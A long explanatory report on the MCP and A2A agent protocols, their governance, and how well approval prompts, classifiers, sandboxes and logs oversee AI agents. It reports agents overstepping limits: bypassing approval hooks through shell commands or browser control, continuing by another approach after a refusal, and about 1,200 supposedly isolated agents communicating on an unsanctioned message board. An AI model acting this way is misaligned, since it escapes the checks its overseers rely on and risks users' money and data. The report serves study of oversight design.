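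Before MCP had OAuth, most servers ran on the user's own machine, which limited their use in large organisations, according to GitHub. Den Delimarsky, a Microsoft engineer, worked on adding OAuth, and GitHub describes this as a turning point that opened the way to remote servers. The growth in ChatGPT traffic came more than a year after OAuth arrived, so security rules didn't stop MCP from spreading.

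Security rules also don't have to create extra work for each developer. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts a shared login system in front of them. Sohail found that 53 of the 56 Smithery servers that responded required a login, compared with 10 of 20 hosted elsewhere. The difference could be due to more careful developers choosing Smithery, but developers have much less reason to leave out logins when the platform handles them.

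The lack of rules therefore seems to have helped early experiments and then held back business use. This doesn't settle whether a mandatory approval step would have slowed MCP's adoption, because a user can log in once for many calls, whereas an approval step interrupts the user each time.

### Agents that use neither protocol

An agent that can run command-line tools, which are programs operated by typing text commands, can do much of its work without MCP. Models' training data includes many examples of such commands. In August 2025 the developer Zechner (2025) argued that many MCP servers duplicate existing command-line tools and fill a model's limited input with long tool descriptions. GitHub's MCP server was one example, because GitHub already had a command-line program for the same tasks.

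By February 2026 some developers had gone further. A post reproduced in Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) declared MCP "already dying" and noted that two agents, OpenClaw and Pi, didn't support it. ("CLI" stands for command-line interface.) In reply, chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) pointed out that a custom command-line tool also needs explaining to the model, and that the critics overlooked remote servers. According to Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's own guidance has moved towards a similar division, with command-line tools for much local work and MCP for remote services.

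MCP grew rapidly later in 2026, so it wasn't dying, but records of what agents do support part of the critics' case. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected about two million tool calls from open-source developers who had agreed to share their coding sessions. Only 1.4% of the calls used MCP servers that the developers had installed. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million calls by agents that run on GitHub's cloud platform, nearly all of them GitHub's own Copilot agent. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) gives figures from workshops where people who maintain biology databases used Anthropic's Claude Code.

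| Source | Tool calls | Shell commands | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 2.0 million | Over 45% | 1.4% |
| Richards and colleagues | 28.5 million | 37.4% | Not counted separately |
| *Agents for Everyone* | 5,816 | 47% | 13%, all to one server |

These shares cover only coding agents and one group of biologists. A ChatGPT assistant that reads a calendar or sends an email may depend much more on MCP. Tool calls are also a crude measure, because opening a file counts as much as transferring 4,800 euros. Even so, Stein found that software development tools accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads, so the 1.4% is another reason not to treat downloads as use.

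Some shell commands contact other services directly through their programming interfaces (APIs). In the data from Baumann and colleagues, network commands such as `curl`, which can send requests to web services, made up 1.6% of calls, slightly more than MCP. The true share of direct connections is probably higher, because scripts that the agent writes can also contact services. Coding agents can also bypass A2A by using their product's own tools to delegate tasks to subagents. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

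Agents don't always use MCP when it is available. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs of a software task. The agents used only MCP in six runs, only the shell in six and both in six, and called no tools in three. Telling the agent which route to use made little difference. When the researchers removed the login details needed for the alternative route, all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls stayed on the command line.

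An approval step on `pay_invoice` may therefore not be enough. If the bookkeeping agent also has a shell and the password for the bank's API, it can pay the invoice with a command instead. The host can ask for approval before running the command, but it has to work out from the text that the command would move money. Keeping the password away from the shell is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

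Browser control leads to a similar problem, even when it runs through MCP. Stein estimates from downloads that tools for taking action grew from 27% of MCP tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a computer. An agent with such a tool could log in to the bank's website, fill in the payment form and press "Pay". Each step would be a valid MCP call, but the last might contain only an instruction to click a button.

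## Who decides what the protocols say?

A fairly small group of engineers could change MCP's advice on keeping a human in the loop from a SHOULD to a MUST. Each protocol has its own maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes to it. The companies in the Agentic AI Foundation fund the organisation that hosts MCP and A2A, but this doesn't give them a vote on the text. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the US government's standards agency have also begun work on agents, but neither can tell the maintainers what to write.

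### How both protocols reached the Linux Foundation

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, about ten weeks after its launch. Anthropic kept MCP for a little over a year. The technology news site The Stack traces the idea of a joint foundation to Block, the company behind Cash App. Block released its agent software, goose, as open source in January 2025, then asked the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for it. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and the two companies thought one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI soon joined them with AGENTS.md, a format for files containing project-specific instructions for coding agents. The Linux Foundation announced the result, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), on 9 December 2025.

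A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the foundation as protection from "single-vendor constraints", but A2A had already left Google's ownership fourteen months earlier. The Linux Foundation runs both the AAIF and A2A's previous host, so the main change is that A2A now shares a funding body with MCP.

The Linux Foundation also holds the trademarks, so it controls the names. A2A's open-source licence lets anyone copy the text and publish a modified version, so a company could write one that requires an approval step in every task. The company would have to give that version a different name, and could use it to reach other companies' agents only if those companies adopted it too.

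### What $350,000 buys

Anthropic called the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) "a directed fund under the Linux Foundation" in an announcement that appears in the AAIF's *News*. Companies pay into a directed fund for a stated purpose, and a governing board decides how to spend the money. The Linux Foundation provides the legal and administrative structure, while the projects that benefit keep their own technical rules.

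The AAIF began with eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reported that each paid $350,000 for a seat on the governing board and a vote on budgets, policy and the admission of new projects. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets members nominate someone for a shared board seat and meet the platinum members every quarter. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed 18 gold members at its launch, including IBM, Salesforce, SAP and Shopify, and 23 silver members. If all the platinum and gold members paid the full fee, they contributed $6.4 million.

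The formal powers are divided like this:

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| AAIF governing board | The budget, general strategy, policy and which projects may join |
| AAIF technical committee | The technical assessment of projects that apply |
| Each project's maintainers or steering committee | What the specification says and when a new version comes out |
| Linux Foundation | Use of the trademarks, and the legal framework for the projects |

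A board member who wants MCP to require human approval therefore can't put the change to a board vote. The board can still influence the protocols through its budget, for example by deciding whether to fund security reviews or software that tests that applications show a server's questions properly.

The foundation announced 97 new members in February 2026, along with a new board chair, David Nalley of AWS. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, was head of open source at Block when the foundation began. Such appointments are common in industry foundations because few other people know the projects well, but they also give the founding companies influence beyond their votes.

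### From proposal to release in MCP

Suppose that a developer at a small accounting firm wants every payment call in MCP to carry a record of who approved it. The developer doesn't need a membership or an employer's backing. Anyone may write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the document through which the project considers a significant change. The proposal then goes through these steps:

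1. The developer writes down the problem, the exact change and its effect on existing software, and submits the text to MCP's public repository.
2. A maintainer agrees to sponsor it. Without a sponsor the proposal goes no further, however many people like it.
3. Other developers comment, and the author revises the proposal. The author also needs a working prototype.
4. The core maintainers, who look after the specification as a whole, discuss the proposal and accept it, reject it or send it back for changes.
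5. The author and others complete a reference implementation, a piece of software that shows the change working.
6. The maintainers include the change in a dated revision of the specification.

MCP's lead maintainers can overrule its core maintainers, and the governance rules expect them to give their reasons in public. The first lead maintainers were MCP's creators at Anthropic, Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers. Under the same rules, maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so a company has no reserved seat and can't simply send a replacement when its engineer leaves.

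The release calendar adds some delay. To be in the March 2027 revision, the developer's proposal would have to be ready by about mid-January, when the feature freeze begins. Otherwise, it would wait for the following release, later in 2027.

Interest groups and working groups do much of the work on larger changes. An interest group discusses a problem, such as which labels would help a host judge the risk of a tool, and a working group writes and tests a solution. Neither can change the specification alone, because proposals still go to the core maintainers. A group can make acceptance more likely by settling disagreements first and finding companies to try the prototype.

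The accounting developer could also propose an extension, an optional addition with its own name and version. A client and a server use an extension only if both declare that they support it, so a few companies can try an idea without asking every MCP developer to rewrite software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) lists the framework for extensions among the three most important changes in the July 2026 revision.

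An extension can contain strict rules, such as the approval rule in the draft extension for file transfers, but a MUST in an extension applies only to products that support it. A payment server could refuse clients that lack the approval extension, but it would lose those customers. Other servers would still accept those clients.

Extensions can move into the core protocol. Tasks, the feature for work that takes too long for an ordinary call, first appeared as an experimental part of the core in November 2025. The maintainers made it an extension in July 2026. Under its charter of 4 August 2026, Model Context Protocol's Agents Working Group aims to return Tasks to the core once developers' experience has shown that it is stable. The group must also test any new agent features in prototypes before advancing them. An approval extension could follow the same route, from a trial among a few banks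 and accounting applications to a rule for everyone. Even in the core, though, it could remain optional for developers.

Removing a feature takes longer than adding one. After the maintainers deprecate a feature, such as sampling, they must now keep it in the specification for at least twelve months so that companies have time to change their software.

The twelve-month minimum also gives some protection to oversight hooks. If the maintainers decided in March 2027 to drop elicitation, it would stay in the specification until at least March 2028. However, the policy binds only the specification. The maker of a popular chat application could stop showing servers' questions to its users at any time, and elicitation would then be of little use to those users even though it was still in the specification.

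### How A2A changes

A2A's procedure gives companies a more direct role. Anyone can suggest a change in the project's public repository, where other developers discuss the text and the code. The technical steering committee, which had members from eight companies after IBM joined, is responsible for the specification.

A developer who wanted the payment agent to pass the bank's exact words to the manager would need that committee's support. Several of its members sell the business software that would carry such a request. They know what their customers' finance departments need, but they would also have to pay for changes to their products.

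A2A also has extensions, which developers can try before the committee decides whether to change the main text. The project is using one to test signed credentials during a task. Google gave the protocol away but still has influence over it, because it has engineers on the project and a cloud platform on which customers build A2A agents. However, it can no longer publish a new official version alone.

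### Does one company control the protocols?

The argument that a vendor controls the protocol is stronger for MCP than for A2A. Anthropic's engineers designed MCP, and two of them were the first people with power to overrule the other maintainers. The donation of MCP in December 2025 left this technical governance structure in place. A company that controls neither the protocol's name nor its budget can still have great influence if its employees know the specification best and have the most paid time to work on it.

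The Linux Foundation replied that rivals share the work, and told The Stack that no single member "can steer things unilaterally". The Agentic AI Foundation similarly argues that A2A's supporters, who include direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them controlled the rules.

The risk that other companies would leave probably restrains Anthropic from favouring Claude more than any clause in a charter does. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would notice at once if Anthropic's engineers tried to make MCP work only with Claude. Their own engineers can read the proposal, and the companies could copy the protocol and leave. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is already on MCP's steering committee.

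Shared governance can keep rival companies from gaining an advantage over one another, but the rivals can still agree to leave human approval optional if that suits them all. All 49 founding members that the Agentic AI Foundation named in December 2025 are companies, and many of them sell AI models, agents or the services on which agents run. They compete for customers who may be annoyed by frequent confirmation boxes, so a rule that made every application stop and ask would work against the interests of all of them. No member represents the consumers or office workers who would benefit from the pause.

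Some members have reasons to want better records of approval. Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, said at the foundation's launch that the company would help extend MCP to meet the requirements of regulated financial services. The payment company Adyen is a gold member, and payment companies often have to show who authorised a charge. The membership is therefore somewhat divided on approval, and the companies most likely to support a stricter rule are those that could lose money without one.

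The maker of a popular host can also decide which parts of a specification matter in practice by choosing what to implement. Sampling's rules on human review had little effect for this reason, though no committee voted against them. Even a change that the core maintainers accept unanimously could fail in the same way if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't implement it.

### The IETF takes up agents

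The IETF, which published Bradner's definitions of MUST and SHOULD, has no corporate members. People take part as individuals, anyone can join a mailing list, and groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. Companies still have influence because they pay many of the engineers who do the work.

The IETF's discussion of agent protocols grew out of a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which 125 people attended in person and about as many online. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post by one of the two organisers, is about which parts of agent communication need a standard. One of its five questions is how to keep humans in the loop. In the post's example, an agent arranges a dinner in Shenzhen with a booking service's agent. The user can choose an outdoor table or cancel, and has to confirm if the reservation costs money. The organiser also wonders whether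 a standard would produce prompt fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

The plan changed over the next six months. In January 2026 Dave Raggett summarised a draft charter with three products: a description of the framework, a protocol for keeping a session open between agents or between agents and tools, and a protocol for agents to work together. The group expected to use A2A as a baseline for the third. In March, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) listed "Human in the Loop" as one of four items in the proposed scope. By July the proposal had narrowed to the session protocol and the framework. The chairs' slides for the IETF meeting listed MCP and A2A among related efforts that the group could coordinate with but "cannot direct".

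The IETF's "agentproto" meeting took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) attributed the session to a rush of overlapping protocols over the previous year. The speakers who argued for a working group came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Of these companies, only Cisco was also a founding member of the AAIF.

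The IETF attendance list has 368 names. At the end, the chairs asked eight questions and counted a show of hands on each. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft for the chairs to review, gives the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
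| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The answers look contradictory, because 154 people supported a working group "with this charter" and only 38 thought its scope was right. Many of the supporters probably wanted a group to exist and expected to correct the charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, suggested that people may have heard "is it correct" as "is it complete".

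Commenters disagreed about how much the charter should cover. Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope, because agents would have to pass along very complicated information about permissions and nobody had yet shown that they could do so safely. Farrell suggested that the group could wait for others to build a working example and then fill the gaps. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of new pieces that would help programs whose connections change all the time. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour, and argued that the protocol could at least carry signals to help applications detect misuse, such as faked calls.

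Several people asked why another layer was necessary. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked what would persuade their developers to rebuild on something new. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later. But Jonathan Rosenberg, who had co-organised the Montreal meeting, saw the removal as evidence that a new protocol was needed, because MCP had difficulty combining sessions with large numbers of machines.

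Ted Hardie suggested that the group could limit its work to defining how information about a task travels between several parties that don't fully trust one another, and leave everything else to MCP and A2A. In the invoice example, such a standard might carry the manager's original instruction from the company to the payment provider and then to the bank, but it would not specify whether the bank has to ask the manager before it pays. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the IETF's OAuth group to handle what an agent may do, and the chairs sent questions of agent identity to another group.

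This division of labour makes sense for the IETF, whose groups work best on narrow problems, but approval doesn't fit within any one group's scope. Part of the difficulty, Naveed Ihsanullah said, is that an audit may come months after sessions end and credentials expire, so someone has to keep a lasting record of who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat this as a gap or assume that another group had it covered. Pamela Dingle added that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer reachable.

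The last question in the table may matter most for MCP and A2A. While 137 people were willing to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. An IETF standard is voluntary, so it depends on companies to implement it. The makers of the largest agent applications already have protocols they can change themselves.

### What followed the Vienna meeting

According to the minutes, the show of hands was not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm consensus on the mailing list. The working group also needed a charter approved by the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of the IETF's area directors. Some reports treated the show of hands as a decision. Hayes wrote in Forkast that participants "voted 154-51 to charter" the group.

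The next steps were to open a new mailing list and revise the scope. Krishnan asked for a call for comments with a deadline, to keep the discussion from fading before the next meeting. Some cooperation with the existing protocols had already begun. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba said that a representative of MCP had proposed edits to the charter, and Sam Betts said that the AAIF was preparing a list of common terms that the IETF might adopt. The session request, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, had proposed coordinating with the Linux Foundation's projects mainly through people who work on both sides.

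The agenda for a session on auditing at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco listed agentproto as related work, alongside four established working groups. The listing shows that agentproto had not been abandoned, but it doesn't establish that it had become a working group. The auditing session was also a "birds of a feather" meeting, called to discuss the scope of a possible group on audit records. Its agenda included the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and examples from ordinary users and companies that rent cloud computers.

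A common audit format would make it easier to compare the logs of the company, the payment provider and the bank in a dispute over the 4,800-euro invoice, but all three would still have to agree to share them.

### NIST's voluntary standards work

The US government has chosen to encourage these efforts without writing a rival protocol. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST wants to support industry-led standards and strengthen the US position in international standards bodies. It also wants to help communities develop and maintain open-source protocols for agents, and it plans research on agent security and identity.

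NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and shifted its mission towards innovation and American competitiveness. Even before the change, it could not force AI companies to add approval steps, because it had never had the power to regulate them.

The research on identity comes closest to addressing human approval. NIST's cybersecurity centre has proposed a project on how companies can identify agents, limit their permissions and record what they do. MCP and OAuth are among the standards under consideration. One of the project's questions is how to link an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to authorise an action. If the project succeeds, the bank in the invoice example could check that the finance manager had approved the payment without relying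 on the payment agent's message.

The NIST project can produce guidance and example systems, and companies may ignore both. But buyers can require their suppliers to follow a voluntary NIST document. A federal agency could write it into a contract, and a bank could impose it on its payment providers. The requirement would apply regardless of what MCP's maintainers had decided about the SHOULD in their specification.

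## Do approval prompts give people real control?

If MCP required approval before every payment, a finance manager would see each prompt but might approve it without reading it. In three experiments from 2026, people who saw ordinary approval prompts let through 40% to 86% of the harmful or unrequested actions that researchers had planted. Many applications also show no prompt by default.

### What Claude Code's users approve

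Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked most users for approval before running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. The difference between plans and individual requests is better evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A plan gives the user something to judge, whereas a single command arrives in the middle of other work and may mean little by itself. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure inattention alone. Reviewing plans also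 has a weakness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

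Automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

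The rise could reflect trust, fatigue or preference. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

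These habits have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

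### Do people notice a bad request?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people catch dangerous actions. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers and the classifier together stopped 943 commands, only six of which the classifier missed.

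The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to support making the classifier the default. Still, the testers did worse as sessions went on, which fatigue would explain but low stakes alone would not.

People did better with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time. They could tell the actions apart, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21%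 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some participants probably wanted the actions they approved, since people can welcome help they didn't ask for.

The content of a prompt matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

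| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

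Participants with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took about twice as long and refused a few more safe ones. Each group had only 20 people, so the advantage of the last prompt over the full log could be due to chance. Even with that prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

People may not realise how much they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of 36 people, found that participants were often highly confident while overlooking defects in an agent's programming work. In Yan's experiment, participants reported high control under all three permission systems, including the one that stopped the fewest unrequested actions. A company therefore can't judge its prompts by asking employees whether they feel in control.

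### An illustration: 200 tool calls a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the manager spends 10 seconds reviewing each one, which takes about 33 minutes. If the application asks only about the riskiest 5%, the manager can spend one minute on each of those 10 calls and finish in 10 minutes. That saves about 23 minutes a day, and each risky call is reviewed for six times as long.

Sorting the 200 calls so that the manager carefully reviews ten helps only if the dangerous calls are among those ten. The share of dangerous calls the manager stops is the share the sorting finds multiplied by the share of those the manager refuses. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of unsafe requests with the shortest prompt and about 76% with the best one. If the manager matched the first rate in a quick look at all 200 calls and the second in a careful review of ten,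 the careful review would be safer only if the sorting found at least 59% of the dangerous calls. If it found half, the manager would stop 38%, compared with 45% using the quick prompts. But the 45% figure assumes the manager is as attentive at the 200th prompt as at the first, which Anthropic's results make doubtful.

Choosing the right actions for people to review may not be enough either. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model chose which actions needed a person's decision. It referred ten of the 18, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants still approved 46.1% of those seven, which is no better than the group that reviewed everything. People don't necessarily use the extra time that fewer prompts give them for each decision.

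### Which applications ask by default

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and SDKs for building agents. In a default setup, 32 of them had no approval step for an ordinary MCP tool call. These included 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs, although 12 of the SDKs gave developers a way to add one. Only eight of the 41 showed users a server's elicitation requests by default. Some of the best-known products differ widely:

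| Product | Before an ordinary MCP call | Shows elicitation requests |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Asks, with exceptions for read-only tools and sandboxed servers | Yes |
| Codex CLI | Decides from the tool's annotations | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | No |
| Zed | Asks | No |
| Goose | No approval step | Yes |
| Open WebUI | No approval step | Yes |
| Cline | No approval step | No |
| LibreChat | No approval step | No |
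| OpenAI Agents SDK | No approval step | No |

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) surveyed 1,723 applications on GitHub and found code for a blocking approval step in 37.2%, though the step may not be on by default. One in five had neither an approval step nor a list that limits which tools the agent may use.

Servers seldom make up for this. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools on servers in MCP's official registry have no confirmation step of their own. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Of the 168 such tools in their sample that used elicitation by default, 130 could still run without a person's answer if the host couldn't show the question. Some server developers expect the host to ask, while SDK makers leave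 approval to whoever builds the application, so each side may rely on the other.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool would run with no approval step. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5% because their documentation describes more checks.

In the same calculation, the 60.7% would fall only to 56.7% if every application showed elicitation requests, because so few tools send them. If every application asked users before running any tool that its server hadn't labelled as safe, the share would drop to 5.4%. However, users would also get a prompt in 82.6% of the pairs where a tool had looked risky but wasn't, up from 32.5%, which could reduce the attention they pay to the prompts that matter.

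If servers had to refuse whenever they couldn't reach a person, no destructive tool would run unapproved, but 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal. In some of these, the user would already have approved the call in the host, but the server can't detect that approval.

### How many servers label their tools

Accurate tool annotations would let applications ask for approval less often, and Model Context Protocol blog posts describe confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. But many tools have none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one on 74% of them. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated every one. Without that publisher's tools, the figure was 52.8%.

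*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found annotations on 41.2% of 2,766 tools from servers that run on the user's own computer. Developers tended to annotate either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers).

Neither survey tested whether the labels were correct, but the calculation by Yao and colleagues gives a partial answer. Servers label the remaining 5.4% of destructive tools in the main sample as read-only or non-destructive and run them without confirmation. The share was higher when the researchers included tools that their software had missed.

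An application could ask for approval only when a tool is labelled "destructive", but Trofimov and Novikov found that just 3.1% of tools have this label. An unlabelled tool such as `pay_invoice` would run without the user's approval.

### When the server writes the question

A prompt can mislead even a careful reader because the server writes both the tool's description and any question it sends through elicitation. If the description of `pay_invoice` mentions only a payment but the code also sends the company's supplier list to an outside firm, a confirmation box based on the description will show only the payment. A manager who approves it will also allow the list to be sent, without knowing it.

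A tool's description can be wrong even if the server's developer intends no harm, because the code can change while the description stays the same. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 9.93% of tools had descriptions that didn't match their code. Of the 2,214 servers in the study, 35% had at least one such tool.

A host can help by showing information it holds itself, such as which server will receive the call and the exact supplier and amount. In the best prompt Hossain and colleagues tested, a separate recorder identified the tool, file and recipient without relying on the agent's account. But the host can't guarantee what a remote server will do with the call.

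### Alternatives to approving each action

A company can reduce its reliance on prompts in several ways, only some of which need support from the protocol.

| Alternative | How it could apply to the invoice | What it needs from the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The agent's login allows payments only up to 5,000 euros | A shared way to request and refuse permissions, which MCP has through OAuth |
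| Sandbox | The agent prepares the payment on a machine with no connection to the bank | Nothing |
| Automated review | A second model compares the payment with the manager's instruction | Nothing, if one application does the checking |
| Logs | An accountant checks the payments at the end of the day | Nothing within one company, but a common format across several |
| Reversible actions | The bank holds the payment for an hour so that the manager can cancel it | A standard way to describe holds, undo and outcomes |

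A firm limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but people are reluctant to set one. Yan had a third group write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. This group stopped fewer unrequested actions than the group that was asked to approve every step, even though its few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they applied to. A company might get better results if an administrator set the limits in advance.

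The tools for setting limits also need work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Limiting an agent's access can also constrain it more than refusing its requests. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the agent's login can't make payments, the agent can't make them by trying another approach unless it finds another login.

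Sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other systems, limit the damage from mistakes whether or not anyone notices them. Anthropic describes them as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. They are therefore of limited use for the invoice, since the payment has to reach the bank. In the July 2026 incident that the evaluation group METR investigated, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An oversight hook in a protocol can't catch messages that agents send outside that protocol.

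Automated review has the strongest results, though many of them come from Anthropic, which sells it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and involve the user.

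In an early test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

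Outside researchers have found similar strengths and limits. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks and suggested improvements. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Hossain and colleagues separately built a monitor that tracks where data came from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

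Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the built-in default on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends isolated environments.

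These results complicate the case for requiring human approval in MCP. If Claude Code had to replace its classifier with a prompt for every call, it might catch fewer dangerous commands. Requiring both automated review and human approval for a few serious actions would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide which actions are serious.

Logs are the most common form of oversight, found in 90.8% of applications by Majeed and colleagues, but they help only if someone reads them. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some evidence that including a log in the approval prompt can improve decisions, although the prompt also showed the user's original instruction. An accountant who reads hundreds of entries at the end of the day may do less well, particularly if a problem appears only when several entries are read together.

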